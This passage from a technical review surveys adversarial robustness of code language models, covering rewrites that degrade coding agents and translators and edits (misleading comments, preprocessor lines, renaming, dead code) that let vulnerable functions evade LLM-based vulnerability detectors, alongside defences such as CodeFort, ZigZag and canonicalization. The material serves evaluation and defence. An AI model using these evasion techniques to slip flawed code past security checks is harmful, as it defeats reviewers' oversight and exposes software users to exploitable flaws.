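6. Report clean accuracy, and give separate figures for correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions under attack.
7. Include names and kinds of rewrite that the developers didn't use in training.
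8. Fix the defence before the final adaptive attack, and release the code, model and test programs. If the defence changes afterwards, run a new adaptive attack.

For the smallest programs, an evaluator can also try every renaming to see how close the attacks come to the true worst case. At a hundredth of a second per prediction, trying 10,000 names for one variable takes less than two minutes, but trying every combination for two variables takes about twelve days.

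## Are large code language models robust, and does fine-tuning on rewritten code help?

Most of the defences so far protect classifiers that a research group can retrain. Large language models are harder to test and defend because they write, translate and repair code, many run only on their owners' servers, and one answer can take many steps. Evaluators therefore seldom search for the most damaging rewrite of a program. They usually change each program at random, or take rewritten programs from an existing benchmark, and compare the model's score with its score on the originals. This measures the average drop in score on unfamiliar code, but an attacker who searched for damaging rewrites could cause a larger drop.

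### Coding agents on rewritten repositories

Mahmud and colleagues took the most care to separate the effect of rewriting from chance. In August 2026 they reported tests on 54 issues from real Python projects, using four models and two agent programs, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. For each issue, they ran every combination of model and agent program 20 times on the original repository and once on each of 20 randomly rewritten versions, for a total of 17,280 runs. Each rewritten version combined three transformations, which typically targeted about 7% of the source lines.

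The average losses were small. Across the four models, mini-SWE-agent resolved 1.25 percentage points fewer runs on issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified and 1.88 fewer on those from SWE-bench Pro. OpenCode lost 1.65 points on Verified and 3.65 on Pro. But no model was consistently the most robust. Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points on Verified with mini-SWE-agent and 5.2 with OpenCode. Claude Opus 4.5 with mini-SWE-agent lost 1.8 points on Verified and 6.7 on Pro, the largest drop. Three issues accounted for about two-thirds of that drop, so rewriting can matter a great deal on a few tasks even when the average loss is small.

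Rewriting also raised the cost of resolved runs on Verified for all eight combinations of model and agent program, by up to 23%. The transcripts suggest some reasons for the extra work and the failures. Opus searched a project for a keyword from the issue and was misled by unused strings that the rewriting had inserted. Kimi K2.5 attributed a failing test to a string that the rewriting had split in two, and submitted a wrong patch.

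Some agents removed the changes. MiniMax M2.5 found them in the project's latest commit and restored the earlier code. Agents did this so often that Mahmud and colleagues limited how many files could receive planted strings and methods. An attacker who also controlled the project's history could make the changes harder to undo.

### Translation between languages

*SoK*, the December 2025 study of AI coding tools, tested six models on translating functions between Java and Python. The rewritten functions came from an existing benchmark that changes code without changing its behaviour, for example by replacing one kind of loop with another. The table gives the ordinary pass rate and, after the slash, the robust pass rate, both averaged over five prompt styles.

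| Model | Reasoning | Java to Python | Python to Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 89.1% / 83.9% | 79.8% / 75.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Switched off | 86.2% / 79.6% | 80.3% / 74.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | No | 82.4% / 76.0% | 74.6% / 69.7% |
| o3 | Yes | 88.9% / 78.4% | 82.1% / 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 85.2% / 73.9% | 79.5% / 71.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | Yes | 88.0% / 76.5% | 55.8% / 38.4% |

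The three models that answered without extended reasoning lost between 4.6 and 6.6 points, and the three reasoning models lost between 7.9 and 17.4. Qwen3 did poorly in Java largely because it often failed to format its answer as the bare static method that the tests required. The models come from different companies and differ in much more than reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning made the reasoning models less robust.

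*SoK* found that reasoning models held up better on a second benchmark. But the code changes in that test delete part of the syntax tree or reorder it, as in Chen and colleagues' earlier experiments, and can break the program. The scores also measured overlap with a reference translation. Under one of the reorderings, o3 fell from 16.8 to 9.0 and Claude Sonnet 4 from 28.9 to 8.9. o3 lost a smaller share of its score, although the two finished almost level.

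Wen, Guo and colleagues tested translation into Python from four other languages in September 2026. Besides the small changes for GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-Coder-30B, obfuscation lowered CodeLlama-7B's score from 57.1% to 48.9% and DeepSeek-Coder-V2's from 76.5% to 73.0%. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B's score rose from 53.9% to 67.2%. Obfuscation shouldn't make a program that much easier to understand, so something else probably held down the score on the original code. The cause may be the limit of 2,500 output tokens, which a model that reasons at length can use up before it finishes. They also write that Qwen3-Coder-30B lost about three points, but their results table shows a gain of 2.2.

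The high scores of the strongest models may overstate how well they read obfuscated code. The 164 problems extend HumanEval, a benchmark public since 2021, so a model may have memorized the solutions. The prompt also specified the function signature to match, which can reveal the function's purpose even when the original names are missing from the obfuscated code.

### Summaries and predicted outputs

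For summaries, much of the recent evidence comes from removing names from the code, which lowered models' scores by up to 29 points in the 2025 tests by Le, Pham and colleagues. *Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on changes optimized against a small seq2seq network, not against the language models. The attack could change up to five places in a Python function by renaming things or inserting print statements and dead code. The models had to pick the function's name from a list of 500.

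The attack succeeded on 29.5% of the functions that GPT-3.5 had named correctly before the attack, compared with 23.0% for Claude 2 and 21.0% for GPT-4. These models are several generations old, and an attack aimed directly at them might have succeeded more often.

Spiess and colleagues found that most models are robust when predicting a program's output, with a few unexpected exceptions among frontier models, such as GPT-5.2. A model may also score lower on rewritten code because it had memorized the original. *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) tests for this by having seven models repair more than 1,000 original bugs and more than 1,000 transformed ones. It also ranks the code by its familiarity to each model, measured by the probability the model assigns to the text. A larger drop in performance on familiar code would suggest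 memorization.

### Training a code generator on rewritten programs

When a model's output is code, a name changed in the input must also change in the output, so robust training has to adjust the target. *CodeFort* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes two kinds of rewrite. Let $x$ be the start of a program, $y$ its correct continuation and $T$ a rewrite. If $T$ is context-free, such as rewording a comment, $y$ is still a correct continuation of $T(x)$. If $T$ is context-sensitive, such as a renaming, the continuation must be $T(y)$.

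Ordinary augmentation has a further problem here. Code generators learn by predicting each token from the ones before it, so a model trained on programs with added dead code also learns to write dead code. CodeFort keeps the inserted tokens in the input but leaves them out of the loss:

$$L=-\sum_{i\,:\,m_i\neq F}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where $m_i=F$ marks a token that a context-free rewrite inserted or changed. Suppose the training program contains `total = 0`, then an added `if False: t = 1`, then `return total`. The model reads all three lines, but the loss counts only its predictions for the first and last.

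CodeFort adds three more components:

- Each batch contains some programs in both original and rewritten form, instead of replacing the originals.
- A second loss term penalises differences between the model's predictions on the two versions. It covers only the tokens that the rewrite left alone, since the versions can differ in length.
- A third term hides some variable and function names from the model's attention and asks for the same predictions, to weaken its reliance on them.

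Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of CodeGen, a code model from before ChatGPT. They applied at most two random rewrites to each selected program, without searching for the rewrites that hurt the model most. They then tested the models on short Python problems, with ten random variants for each kind of change. The table gives pass@1, the share of problems solved at the first attempt, on the original problems and then on the worst of the ten variants.

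| Training | 350 million parameters | 2 billion | 6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 21.9% / 4.3% | 38.1% / 11.7% | 44.3% / 13.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 23.7% / 7.5% | 39.6% / 16.7% | 47.3% / 20.2% |
| Data augmentation | 24.1% / 10.6% | 38.8% / 22.9% | 45.3% / 28.1% |
| CodeFort | 24.7% / 12.5% | 38.3% / 23.2% | 45.5% / 29.6% |

CodeFort raised the worst-of-ten score by 5.0 to 9.4 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Plain data augmentation alone achieved 63% to 96% of that gain. Clean accuracy rose by a point for the smallest model, but fell by 1.3 points for the middle model and 1.7 for the largest.

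The averages conceal a sharp difference between rewritten code and reworded instructions. These are the worst-of-ten scores for the largest model:

| Training | Reworded description | Changed function name | Rewritten code | Changed layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 12.8% | 14.4% | 2.2% | 25.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20.2% | 22.2% | 2.6% | 35.8% |
| Data augmentation | 20.5% | 21.9% | 27.7% | 42.2% |
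| CodeFort | 23.1% | 22.5% | 27.7% | 44.9% |

More training on ordinary code made the model much better at handling reworded descriptions but almost no better at handling rewritten code. Training on rewritten programs raised the score on rewritten code from 2.6% to 27.7%, and CodeFort's extra components did not raise it further. Fine-tuning on rewritten code clearly helped a generator of this age and size.

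The worst-of-ten score is also lowered by random variation in the model's answers. Zhang and colleagues sampled five answers per problem. A model that solves a problem nine times in ten, whatever the wording, would succeed on all ten independent attempts only 35% of the time. Random variation can't explain the sharp drop on rewritten code, because it also affected the layout test, where the model scored far higher. But it makes these losses look larger than losses in studies that average over rewrites.

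When Zhang and colleagues added components one at a time to the smallest model, the simple parts again helped most. In one series they changed only the treatment of context-free rewrites. Augmentation scored 10.6%, and leaving the inserted tokens out of the loss raised this to 11.1%. Pairing both versions in a batch, with the second loss term, reached 11.5%. Contrastive learning, the basis of ContraCode and CLAW, scored only 7.8% by itself, against 7.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. They suggest that one vector for a whole program is too coarse for a model that has to predict every token.

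The training and test rewrites both came from ReCode, a benchmark of perturbations for code generation, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would handle other kinds of rewrites. *SemRep* (2026) applies explicit training on semantics-preserving transformations to code editing. It suggests this could help because the model might convert rewritten code to a more standard form or learn that the original and rewritten versions are equivalent. Its robustness test also follows ReCode.

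### Fine-tuning on perturbed instructions

The most extensive recent fine-tuning experiment changed the instructions and left the code alone. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning*, used five models with between one and seven billion parameters, and trained one of them at two levels of numerical precision. Their training set had 30,087 programming requests with answers. They perturbed the requests at three levels:

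- Character changes added typing errors, swapped letters or altered capitals.
- Word changes inserted or substituted synonyms, or changed a word's ending.
- Sentence changes translated the text into another language and back, or moved it into the past or future tense.

They fine-tuned 33 versions of each of the six set-ups, 198 in all, using different mixtures and amounts of data. The table shows pass@1 on HumanEval, first with the original requests and then with requests that mix all the perturbations.

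| Model | As released | Ordinary fine-tuning | Perturbed fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase-1B | 15.3% / 3.0% | 21.3% / 17.9% | 20.2% / 17.7% |
| StarCoderBase-3B | 20.2% / 3.1% | 25.3% / 23.6% | 24.3% / 23.8% |
| CodeGen-2B | 14.3% / 4.7% | 13.8% / 14.3% | 14.2% / 14.7% |
| CodeLlama-7B, 32-bit | 28.7% / 3.2% | 35.4% / 25.4% | 33.0% / 29.3% |
| CodeLlama-7B, 16-bit | 28.6% / 3.1% | 37.9% / 31.3% | 37.5% / 33.0% |
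| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 49.4% / 20.2% | 51.5% / 45.2% | 50.0% / 42.4% |
| Average | 26.1% / 6.2% | 30.9% / 26.3% | 29.9% / 26.8% |

Liu and colleagues say that perturbed training usually lowers clean pass@1 by "around 1% - 3%" compared with ordinary fine-tuning. These are percentage points. In the table, four set-ups lost between 1.0 and 2.4 points, one lost 0.4 and one gained 0.4. StarCoderBase-1B's loss of 1.1 points is about 5% of its score. After perturbed training, five of the six set-ups still did better on clean requests than the released model.

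They measure robustness by relative degradation, the fraction of its clean score that a model loses on perturbed requests. This averaged 78.2% for the released models, 12.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.2% after perturbed fine-tuning. The 4.6-point drop between the two kinds of fine-tuning matches the 4 to 6 points they report as typical, but it depends heavily on 32-bit CodeLlama, which improved by 17 points. The other five set-ups improved by an average of 2.1 points, and one of them, DeepSeek-Coder, got worse by three.

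A falling clean score also lowers relative degradation. The average pass@1 on perturbed requests rose by half a point, from 26.3% to 26.8%, while the clean average fell by one point. About two-thirds of the narrowing between clean and perturbed scores therefore came from worse performance on clean requests. The clearest case is StarCoderBase-1B, whose relative degradation on character changes fell from 32.9% to 12.9% after training on such changes. Its score on them rose by 1.3 points, while its clean score fell by 3.4.

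Half a point is also small compared with other variation in the experiment. The two CodeLlama set-ups differ only in numerical precision, yet after ordinary fine-tuning they scored 25.4% and 31.3% on the perturbed requests. On this mixed test, none of the four main training mixtures improved relative degradation statistically significantly over ordinary fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues did find significant gains when they pooled tests, and these were largest for training on character changes and on mixtures. Training on sentence changes gave no significant gain.

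The recommended share of training requests to perturb is 50–70%. In that range, clean scores fell by less than five points and relative degradation fell by up to about 20 points. Doubling the training set helped most models, but tripling it usually brought no further improvement.

Fine-tuning of any kind produced nearly all the improvement over the released models, as it did for reworded descriptions in CodeFort's tests. Liu and colleagues did not perturb variable or function names, so their results provide little evidence about rewritten code, where ordinary fine-tuning had not helped CodeGen.

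### Telling the model to undo the attack

Users of a closed model can't retrain it, but they can change the prompt. Zhang and colleagues tried two such defences in their 2023 experiments on naming functions. One showed the model some attacked functions with their correct names. The other told it to remove false conditions and print statements before answering. Both assume the defender knows which changes the attacker makes.

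For GPT-4, the examples cut the attack's success rate from 21.0% to 14.6%, and the instruction cut it to 16.6%. Zhang and colleagues then gave GPT-4 pairs of original and attacked programs and asked it to write the instruction itself. The resulting prompts lowered the success rate to 4.3%, or 3.9% when GPT-4 was also told the types of change. With these prompts, GPT-4 also misnamed about 5% of the unmodified functions it had first named correctly, so this particular attack no longer made functions harder to name.

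However, this was not an adaptive test, because the attack took no account of the prompt.

Zhang and colleagues also let the models answer "I don't know". GPT-3.5 did so on 83% of attacked functions, but also on 28% of ordinary ones, where its accuracy fell from 60.7% to 40.6%. GPT-4 never used the option in these tests, so it gained no protection.

Restoring obfuscated code before translation rarely helped in later tests by Wen, Guo and colleagues, and it cut DeepSeek-Coder-V2's pass rate from 73.0% to 60.7%. The 2023 defence may have worked better because the model only had to choose a name, not write out the restored function. In 2026 the model translated from its own restored version, so one wrong loop bound in that version could make the translation wrong.

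*SoK* found that asking for step-by-step reasoning, asking for an explanation first or giving examples had limited benefits for robustness compared with direct requests. The main exception was Qwen3 writing Java, where examples helped.

### Why min-max training is rare at this scale

CodeFort and Liu et al. both chose their code changes at random before training, so neither solved the inner maximization that defines adversarial training. Three obstacles make this maximization difficult for large models.

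The search takes a lot of computation. An attacker who tried just 100 versions of a repository, running an agent 20 times on each to average out chance, would need 2,000 runs for a single issue. At that rate, Mahmud and colleagues' 17,280 runs would cover eight issues. Min-max training would have to repeat such a search for thousands of examples as the weights changed. Gradients speed up the search for a model that predicts tokens directly, but an agent also runs commands and reads their output, and gradients can't pass through those steps.

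Only the owner of a closed-weight model can compute its gradients. Some companies let customers pay to fine-tune a model, so an outsider could attack it with queries and use the successful rewrites as training data. Zhang and colleagues expected this to be very expensive and to have limited effect.

A code generation request, such as one for a sorting function, also has many correct answers, but the usual training loss compares the output with only one of them, token by token. The rewrite that raises this loss most may only lead the model to write a different program that works equally well. Running tests would show whether the output is wrong, but a pass or fail result has no gradient.

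### Have scale and reasoning made robust training unnecessary?

Larger CodeGen models were not noticeably more robust than smaller ones. The released models with 350 million, two billion and six billion parameters all lost about 96% of their score on the worst of ten code rewrites. Augmenting the largest model's training data with rewritten code cut its loss to 48%.

Newer models do far better than CodeGen, but they differ from it in training data and methods as well as size, and their tests were easier. An average loss of a few points under random rewriting can't be compared directly with a loss on the worst of ten rewrites. Among the newer models, general ability seems to help, since the two strongest models tested by Wen, Guo and colleagues lost little or nothing, but Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 show that it doesn't guarantee robustness. The evidence on reasoning is mixed, and none of these comparisons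 isolates its effect.

Robust training is probably less necessary than it was for handling ordinary variation in coding style. Current agents lose at most a few points in most set-ups, and robust fine-tuning lowered the clean accuracy of the larger CodeGen models by one or two points, so it may now bring little benefit. It is still unclear whether models need robust training against a determined attacker, because random rewriting can badly understate the danger, as it would have in the NameTrap experiments.

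An evaluator could settle the question about reasoning by running one model with its reasoning switched on and off, on the same rewritten programs and enough times to average out chance. Testing the effect of scale would require models that share their training data and differ only in size. Testing robust training would require two copies of a current model, one fine-tuned on ordinary programs and the other on rewritten ones, with the same number of updates. The evaluator would then search for damaging rewrites against each copy separately, including kinds that neither had seen in training. If the copy trained on ordinary programs were as robust as the other, robust training would no longer be worth doing for that model.

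## Can vulnerability detectors be trained to withstand evasive rewriting?

A vulnerability detector checks source code, usually one function at a time, for security flaws. Some companies run such detectors automatically before they accept new code. An attacker therefore has good reason to search for a rewrite that gets a flaw past the detector while leaving the flaw in place. Attackers have little to gain from making a model misname a method.

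A detector should give the same answer when an attacker rewrites most of a function without changing what it does, but a different answer when a developer fixes the flaw, even if the fix only changes `>` to `>=`. Most robust training addresses only the first requirement, and a model that learns to ignore small differences in the text may also overlook fixes.

Judging a detector requires both its recall, the share of vulnerable functions it flags, and its false-alarm rate, the share of safe functions it flags. A detector that flagged everything would be impossible to evade, but its false-alarm rate would be 100%. One that flagged functions at random would have equal recall and false-alarm rates, so the gap between the two shows how much a detector has learned. *LLMxCPG* (2025), which describes a detector built on a language model, reports that rewriting the functions in one dataset even raised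 recall, but lowered precision, the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable.

### Training on one rewrite and testing on another

*Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (Risse and Böhme, 2023) set the standard experiment for this task. It tested six detectors, including CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder, with 11 semantics-preserving transformations. For each transformation, Risse and Böhme rewrote the test programs and measured how much the detectors' scores fell. They then trained new detectors, some on programs rewritten the same way and others on programs rewritten a different way. The table gives the average change in score, in percentage points, compared with ordinary training and testing. Devign is a dataset of C functions from two open-source projects, and VulDeePecker contains samples of C and C++ code.

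| Training programs | Test programs | Devign, accuracy | VulDeePecker, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Rewritten | −2.5 | −4.3 |
| Rewritten | Same rewrite | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| Rewritten | Different rewrite | −3.2 | −5.9 |

Training detectors on the same rewrite used to evade them restored about two-thirds of the lost performance. Training on a different rewrite made the loss worse on average. The extra loss on Devign was small, but it appeared for all six detectors.

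The experiment was harsher than ordinary data augmentation because Risse and Böhme rewrote every training program and kept no originals. A detector trained only on functions with an added comment may do badly when the comment is missing. In a further test, they applied randomly chosen rewrites to the training programs, excluding the one used in testing. This recovered part of the lost performance, although some of the remaining rewrites resembled the excluded one. Training on a varied mixture therefore offers some protection against a new rewrite, but less than training on that rewrite directly.

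The losses are also averages over fixed rewrites that nobody had tuned to fool a particular detector. Randomly renaming a function or its parameters lowered accuracy by about a point or less, far less than ALERT's searches did.

### Telling a flaw from its fix

For their second test, Risse and Böhme collected the patched version of each vulnerable function in Devign. The resulting dataset, VulnPatchPairs, has about 26,200 functions, half of them vulnerable. The table gives accuracy averaged over the six detectors.

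| Trained on | Tested on ordinary Devign | Tested on vulnerable and patched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Devign | 65.7% | 43.4% |
| Vulnerable and patched pairs | 55.9% | 59.8% |

Detectors with ordinary training did worse than random guessing on the pairs. Training on pairs raised their score to about 60%, but they then did worse on ordinary test programs.

A detector that couldn't distinguish a function from its patched version would give both the same label and score exactly 50%. CodeBERT scored 29.4%, so in at least 41% of pairs it must have labeled the vulnerable version safe and the patched one vulnerable. Scores below 50% may arise because the two versions differ in more than the fix. Risse and Böhme took the vulnerable functions from the existing dataset but extracted the patched ones directly from the projects, which could have introduced differences in formatting.

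Labelling errors also limit the score a detector can achieve. When Risse and Böhme examined 100 functions labelled vulnerable, they confirmed a flaw in 68, found none in 23 and could not decide on 9. If the unpatched version of a function has no flaw, there is no sound basis for classifying the patched version differently.

### Fine-tuned language models and the "Semantic Trap"

Language models with several billion parameters have the same difficulty after fine-tuning. In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) call this the Semantic Trap, in which a model learns what vulnerable functions tend to look like without learning what makes them vulnerable. They built two datasets that share 24,747 vulnerable C and C++ functions. One adds 19,418 patched versions, and the other adds 19,418 unrelated safe functions.

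They fine-tuned five models with about seven or eight billion parameters in two ways. Some learned to give only a verdict. Others learned to explain their reasoning first, from explanations that a stronger model had written with the correct answer in front of it. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, given as recall and then the false-alarm rate:

| Trained on | Tested on | Verdict only | With reasoning |
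|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated safe functions | Unrelated safe functions | 84.4% / 22.8% | 61.2% / 26.7% |
| Unrelated safe functions | Patched functions | 97.5% / 94.4% | 63.4% / 59.7% |
| Patched functions | Patched functions | 72.4% / 62.5% | 49.3% / 43.0% |
| Patched functions | Unrelated safe functions | 77.1% / 74.9% | 50.3% / 48.2% |

The model in the first row flags almost all safe functions when they are patched versions of vulnerable ones, and the gap between its recall and false-alarm rate shrinks from 62 points to 3. Training on patched functions widens the gap only to 10 points. Reasoning lowers false alarms on patched code, but it lowers recall by about as much, so the model mostly flags fewer functions without getting better at recognising fixes.

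The 94.4% may be an overestimate. Both datasets contain the same vulnerable functions, so the model's recall should be similar in the first two rows, yet it rises from 84.4% to 97.5%. If the researchers split each dataset into training and test programs separately, the model would have seen most of the second test's vulnerable functions during training. It could then have flagged them and their near-identical patches from memory. The researchers' description of the splits doesn't rule this out. The third row doesn't have this problem because its training and test functions come from one split.

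F1 is misleading on these pairs. A detector that flagged every function would score about 72, and the model that flags 94% of patched functions scores 72.7. Training on pairs lowers the score to 66.1, even though the model gets better at telling vulnerable functions from their patched versions.

Huang and colleagues also rewrote the test functions in seven ways that preserved their behaviour. F1 fell by 3.9 to 7.2 points for the models that gave only a verdict, and usually by no more than 1.1 points for those that reasoned. But the reasoning models had less performance to lose. On paired code, their recall was only 3 to 7 points above their false-alarm rate, and a detector that close to guessing can look stable under almost any rewrite.

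In a separate test on complete pairs, the verdict-only Qwen3-8B was 53.8% accurate when the two versions were almost identical and 64.1% accurate when the patch changed more of the code. But similarity correlated only weakly with performance for all five models, so small patches explain only a little of the problem.

### Recall when every tested edit must fail

Neither of these studies searched for the rewrite that would do the most damage. Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026), in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, did so for six language models, using 5,000 vulnerable C and C++ functions. They tried five kinds of edit designed to have no effect when the program runs. In a sample of 1,434, every edited function compiled for four of the five kinds, and 90.9% compiled for the fifth, renaming. They counted functions that no longer compiled as failed attacks. They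 didn't run the programs, so their only direct test was whether the code still compiled.

The main measure, complete resistance, is the share of a detector's correct detections that survive all five kinds of edit. Multiplying it by clean recall gives the share of all vulnerable functions that the detector still catches. The false-alarm rates come from 500 unedited safe functions.

| Detector | Clean recall | False alarms | Complete resistance | Recall under attack | Edits tuned on |
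|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22.4% | 11.0% | 0.6% | 0.1% | Another model |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 31.0% | 16.8% | 0.1% | Below 0.1% | The detector |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 36.2% | 13.0% | 6.0% | Another model |
| CodeAstra | 69.1% | 70.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | The detector |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6% | 54.4% | 56.0% | 41.2% | Another model |
| StarCoder2-15B | 99.0% | Not reported | 9.6% | 9.5% | The detector |

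Recall under attack fell below 10% for every detector except GPT-5-mini, and even GPT-5-mini flagged attacked vulnerable functions less often than ordinary safe ones. The detectors were also weak before the attack. CodeAstra flagged safe functions as often as vulnerable ones, so its 69% recall doesn't show that it can find flaws. StarCoder2's 99% recall could result from flagging nearly everything.

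GPT-5-mini faced an easier test than three of the other models, because Sun and colleagues tuned the edits used against it on a different model. Renaming succeeded against 26.9% of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's detections when it was tuned on a smaller model, and 92.6% when it was tuned on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B itself. GPT-5-mini is the newest of the six and dates from August 2025, so the results don't show how current frontier models would do.

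Requiring a detector to withstand every kind of edit also makes the test much harder. Each of the five kinds succeeded against at most 28.1% of GPT-5-mini's detections, but 44.0% of the detections failed against at least one kind.

The same model can look robust in a milder test. *SoK*, the 2025 study of AI coding tools, tested six language models and a fine-tuned UniXcoder against a fixed list of attacks. GPT-4o was the most robust, with an average relative change in accuracy of about 4.4%, compared with 6.1% for UniXcoder and 19.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, an attacker could hide 87% of the flaws that GPT-4o had detected. The two studies used different versions of GPT-4o and different test functions. They also measured robustness differently, since *SoK* averaged over fixed attacks, while Sun and colleagues tuned their attacks and counted a detection as lost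 if any one of them worked.

*SoK* also found little relation between robustness and performance on unmodified code. On that code, UniXcoder had an F1 of about 0.85 and the language models scored between 0.61 and 0.66, though UniXcoder had the advantage of training on the same dataset.

### ZigZag and training with two classifiers

An early defence designed for this task, ZigZag, comes from Li, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Making Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detectors Robust*. It divides a detector into a feature extractor, which turns code into a vector, and two classifiers that read the vector. After training all three parts on the original programs, it alternates between two steps:

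1. Keep the extractor fixed. Train the classifiers to stay correct on the original programs but to disagree as much as possible on rewritten programs that at least one of them gets wrong.
2. Keep the classifiers fixed. Train the extractor so that the classifiers agree on all the rewritten programs.

If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the probabilities that the two classifiers give to "vulnerable", the steps minimise

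$$L_{\text{orig}}-\mathbb{E}\,|c_1-c_2|\qquad\text{and then}\qquad \mathbb{E}\,|c_1-c_2|$$

where $L_{\text{orig}}$ is the ordinary loss on the original programs. Suppose the classifiers give a rewritten program probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. The first step tries to widen this gap of 0.6, which exposes a feature that the rewrite has disturbed. The second step tries to close the gap by changing the features. An attacker then has to fool two classifiers that draw the line between safe and vulnerable code in different places.

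The second step rewards agreement even when both classifiers are wrong. The method uses the correct labels of rewritten programs only to choose the hard examples in the first step, so it relies on the original programs to keep the classifiers accurate.

Li and colleagues trained detectors on three kinds of rewrite and tested them on eight. The table gives results for SySeVR, a detector that reads groups of related statements. The figures for ordinary training on rewritten programs are approximate because they come from reported differences.

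| Training | Test programs | Recall | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original programs | Original | 90.1% | 7.0% | 88.1 |
| Original programs | Original and rewritten | 31.9% | 19.9% | 35.7 |
| Ordinary training with rewrites | Original and rewritten | About 68% | About 15% | 69.8 |
| ZigZag | Original | 89.1% | 2.2% | 92.0 |
| ZigZag | Original and rewritten | 80.8% | 8.4% | 81.7 |

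ZigZag raised recall and lowered false alarms on the combined test set, so the detector did not simply flag more code. Ordinary training with rewritten programs provided 34 of the 46 points gained in F1, and ZigZag's two-classifier method added the other 12. Training with ZigZag took 11.5 hours, compared with 4.7 for ordinary training with rewrites and 2.5 without them. For three other detectors, ZigZag raised F1 on the combined set by 22 to 26 points, while F1 on the original programs changed by anywhere from a gain of 1.0 to a loss of 2.7.

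Unlike the detectors that Risse and Böhme tested, ZigZag did almost as well on unfamiliar rewrites as on familiar ones. With ZigZag, SySeVR's average F1 was 82.5 on the three kinds used in training and 79.5 on the other five. Training on several kinds together with the originals probably helped. But one tool made all eight kinds of rewrite, and in an example from Li and colleagues, it made several changes at once, such as replacing named constants with their values. If it made these changes for the other kinds too, the unfamiliar rewrites would have shared many features with the familiar ones.

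The averages also don't show how often an attacker could succeed by trying several rewrites. Li and colleagues collected 19 real vulnerabilities that the original SySeVR missed after rewriting. The ZigZag version caught each of them in at least one rewritten form but missed 12 of them in at least one other form. They used fixed rewrites and did not search for new ones aimed at the hardened detector.

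### Adversarial fine-tuning of a language model

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B on adversarial examples of all five kinds of edit. They then attacked the hardened model with new edits tuned against it, which the ZigZag study did not do. The table gives attack success rates among the functions that each version of the model correctly flagged.

| Kind of edit | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
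|---|---|---|
| Comments | 42.0% | 0.2% |
| Preprocessor lines, first type | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Preprocessor lines, second type | 65.5% | 16.9% |
| Code that never runs | 86.7% | 68.2% |
| Renaming | 43.5% | 89.6% |

Fine-tuning nearly eliminated two kinds of attack but made the model more vulnerable to renaming, even though its training examples included renamed programs. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the 46-point rise, because repeated renaming attacks on the original model varied with a standard deviation of 11.3 points. Complete resistance rose from 0.13% to 3.88%, while recall on unmodified code fell from 31.0% to 24.7%. The hardened model therefore caught about 1% of the vulnerable functions under attack. Sun and colleagues don't report its false-alarm rate.

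A simpler defence achieved much of the same effect without training. Deleting comments and preprocessor lines before the model reads the code, a form of canonicalization, reduced the success of all three of those attacks to zero. It had no effect on attacks that used renaming or code that never runs. For Llama, deletion raised the number of correct detections on unmodified code by 8.6% and the false-alarm rate from 16.8% to 18.0%. For GPT-4o, it lowered false alarms from 36.2% to 29.8%. These changes suggest that the models' predictions had depended on comments and preprocessor lines.

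The corresponding defence against renaming would be to replace all variable names with placeholders, but Sun and colleagues did not test it. They tried a vote over five randomly renamed copies of the code, which lowered the success rate of renaming attacks by only 1.6 to 8.9 points.

Comments can also mislead a detector through their meaning. *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) found that false safety claims in comments defeated four detectors more than 90% of the time, and that filtering comments beforehand protected the detectors better than warnings in the prompt.

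### Contrastive training and patched code

Contrastive training, discussed earlier, aims to give equivalent programs similar vectors. UniXcoder's pre-training includes a contrastive task. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) reports that four kinds of rewrite, which changed conditions, branches and loops, lowered UniXcoder's performance by only 0.1% on average, while other models lost more. But when Risse and Böhme tested six detectors on Devign, UniXcoder had the largest average loss, at 4.3 points. Its pre-training may have made it robust to only some kinds of rewrite.

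Pulling similar-looking programs together could also make patches harder to recognise. Lu, Rostami Mazrae and Lagaisse (2026), in *PatchCon*, therefore use contrastive training to push vulnerable functions and their patched versions apart. Their method fine-tunes CodeBERT with the ordinary classification loss, a term that draws together functions with the same label, and a penalty on pairs with different labels:

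$$\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{(i,j)\in N} w_{ij}\,\log\!\Big(1+e^{(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)-m)/T}\Big).$$

Here $N$ is the set of such pairs, and $z$, $\mathrm{sim}$ and $T$ have the same meanings as in CLAW's loss. The penalty is small when the similarity is well below the margin $m$ and grows as the vectors become more alike. The weight $w_{ij}$ is 1 for a vulnerable function paired with an unrelated safe one, and larger for a vulnerable function paired with its own patch.

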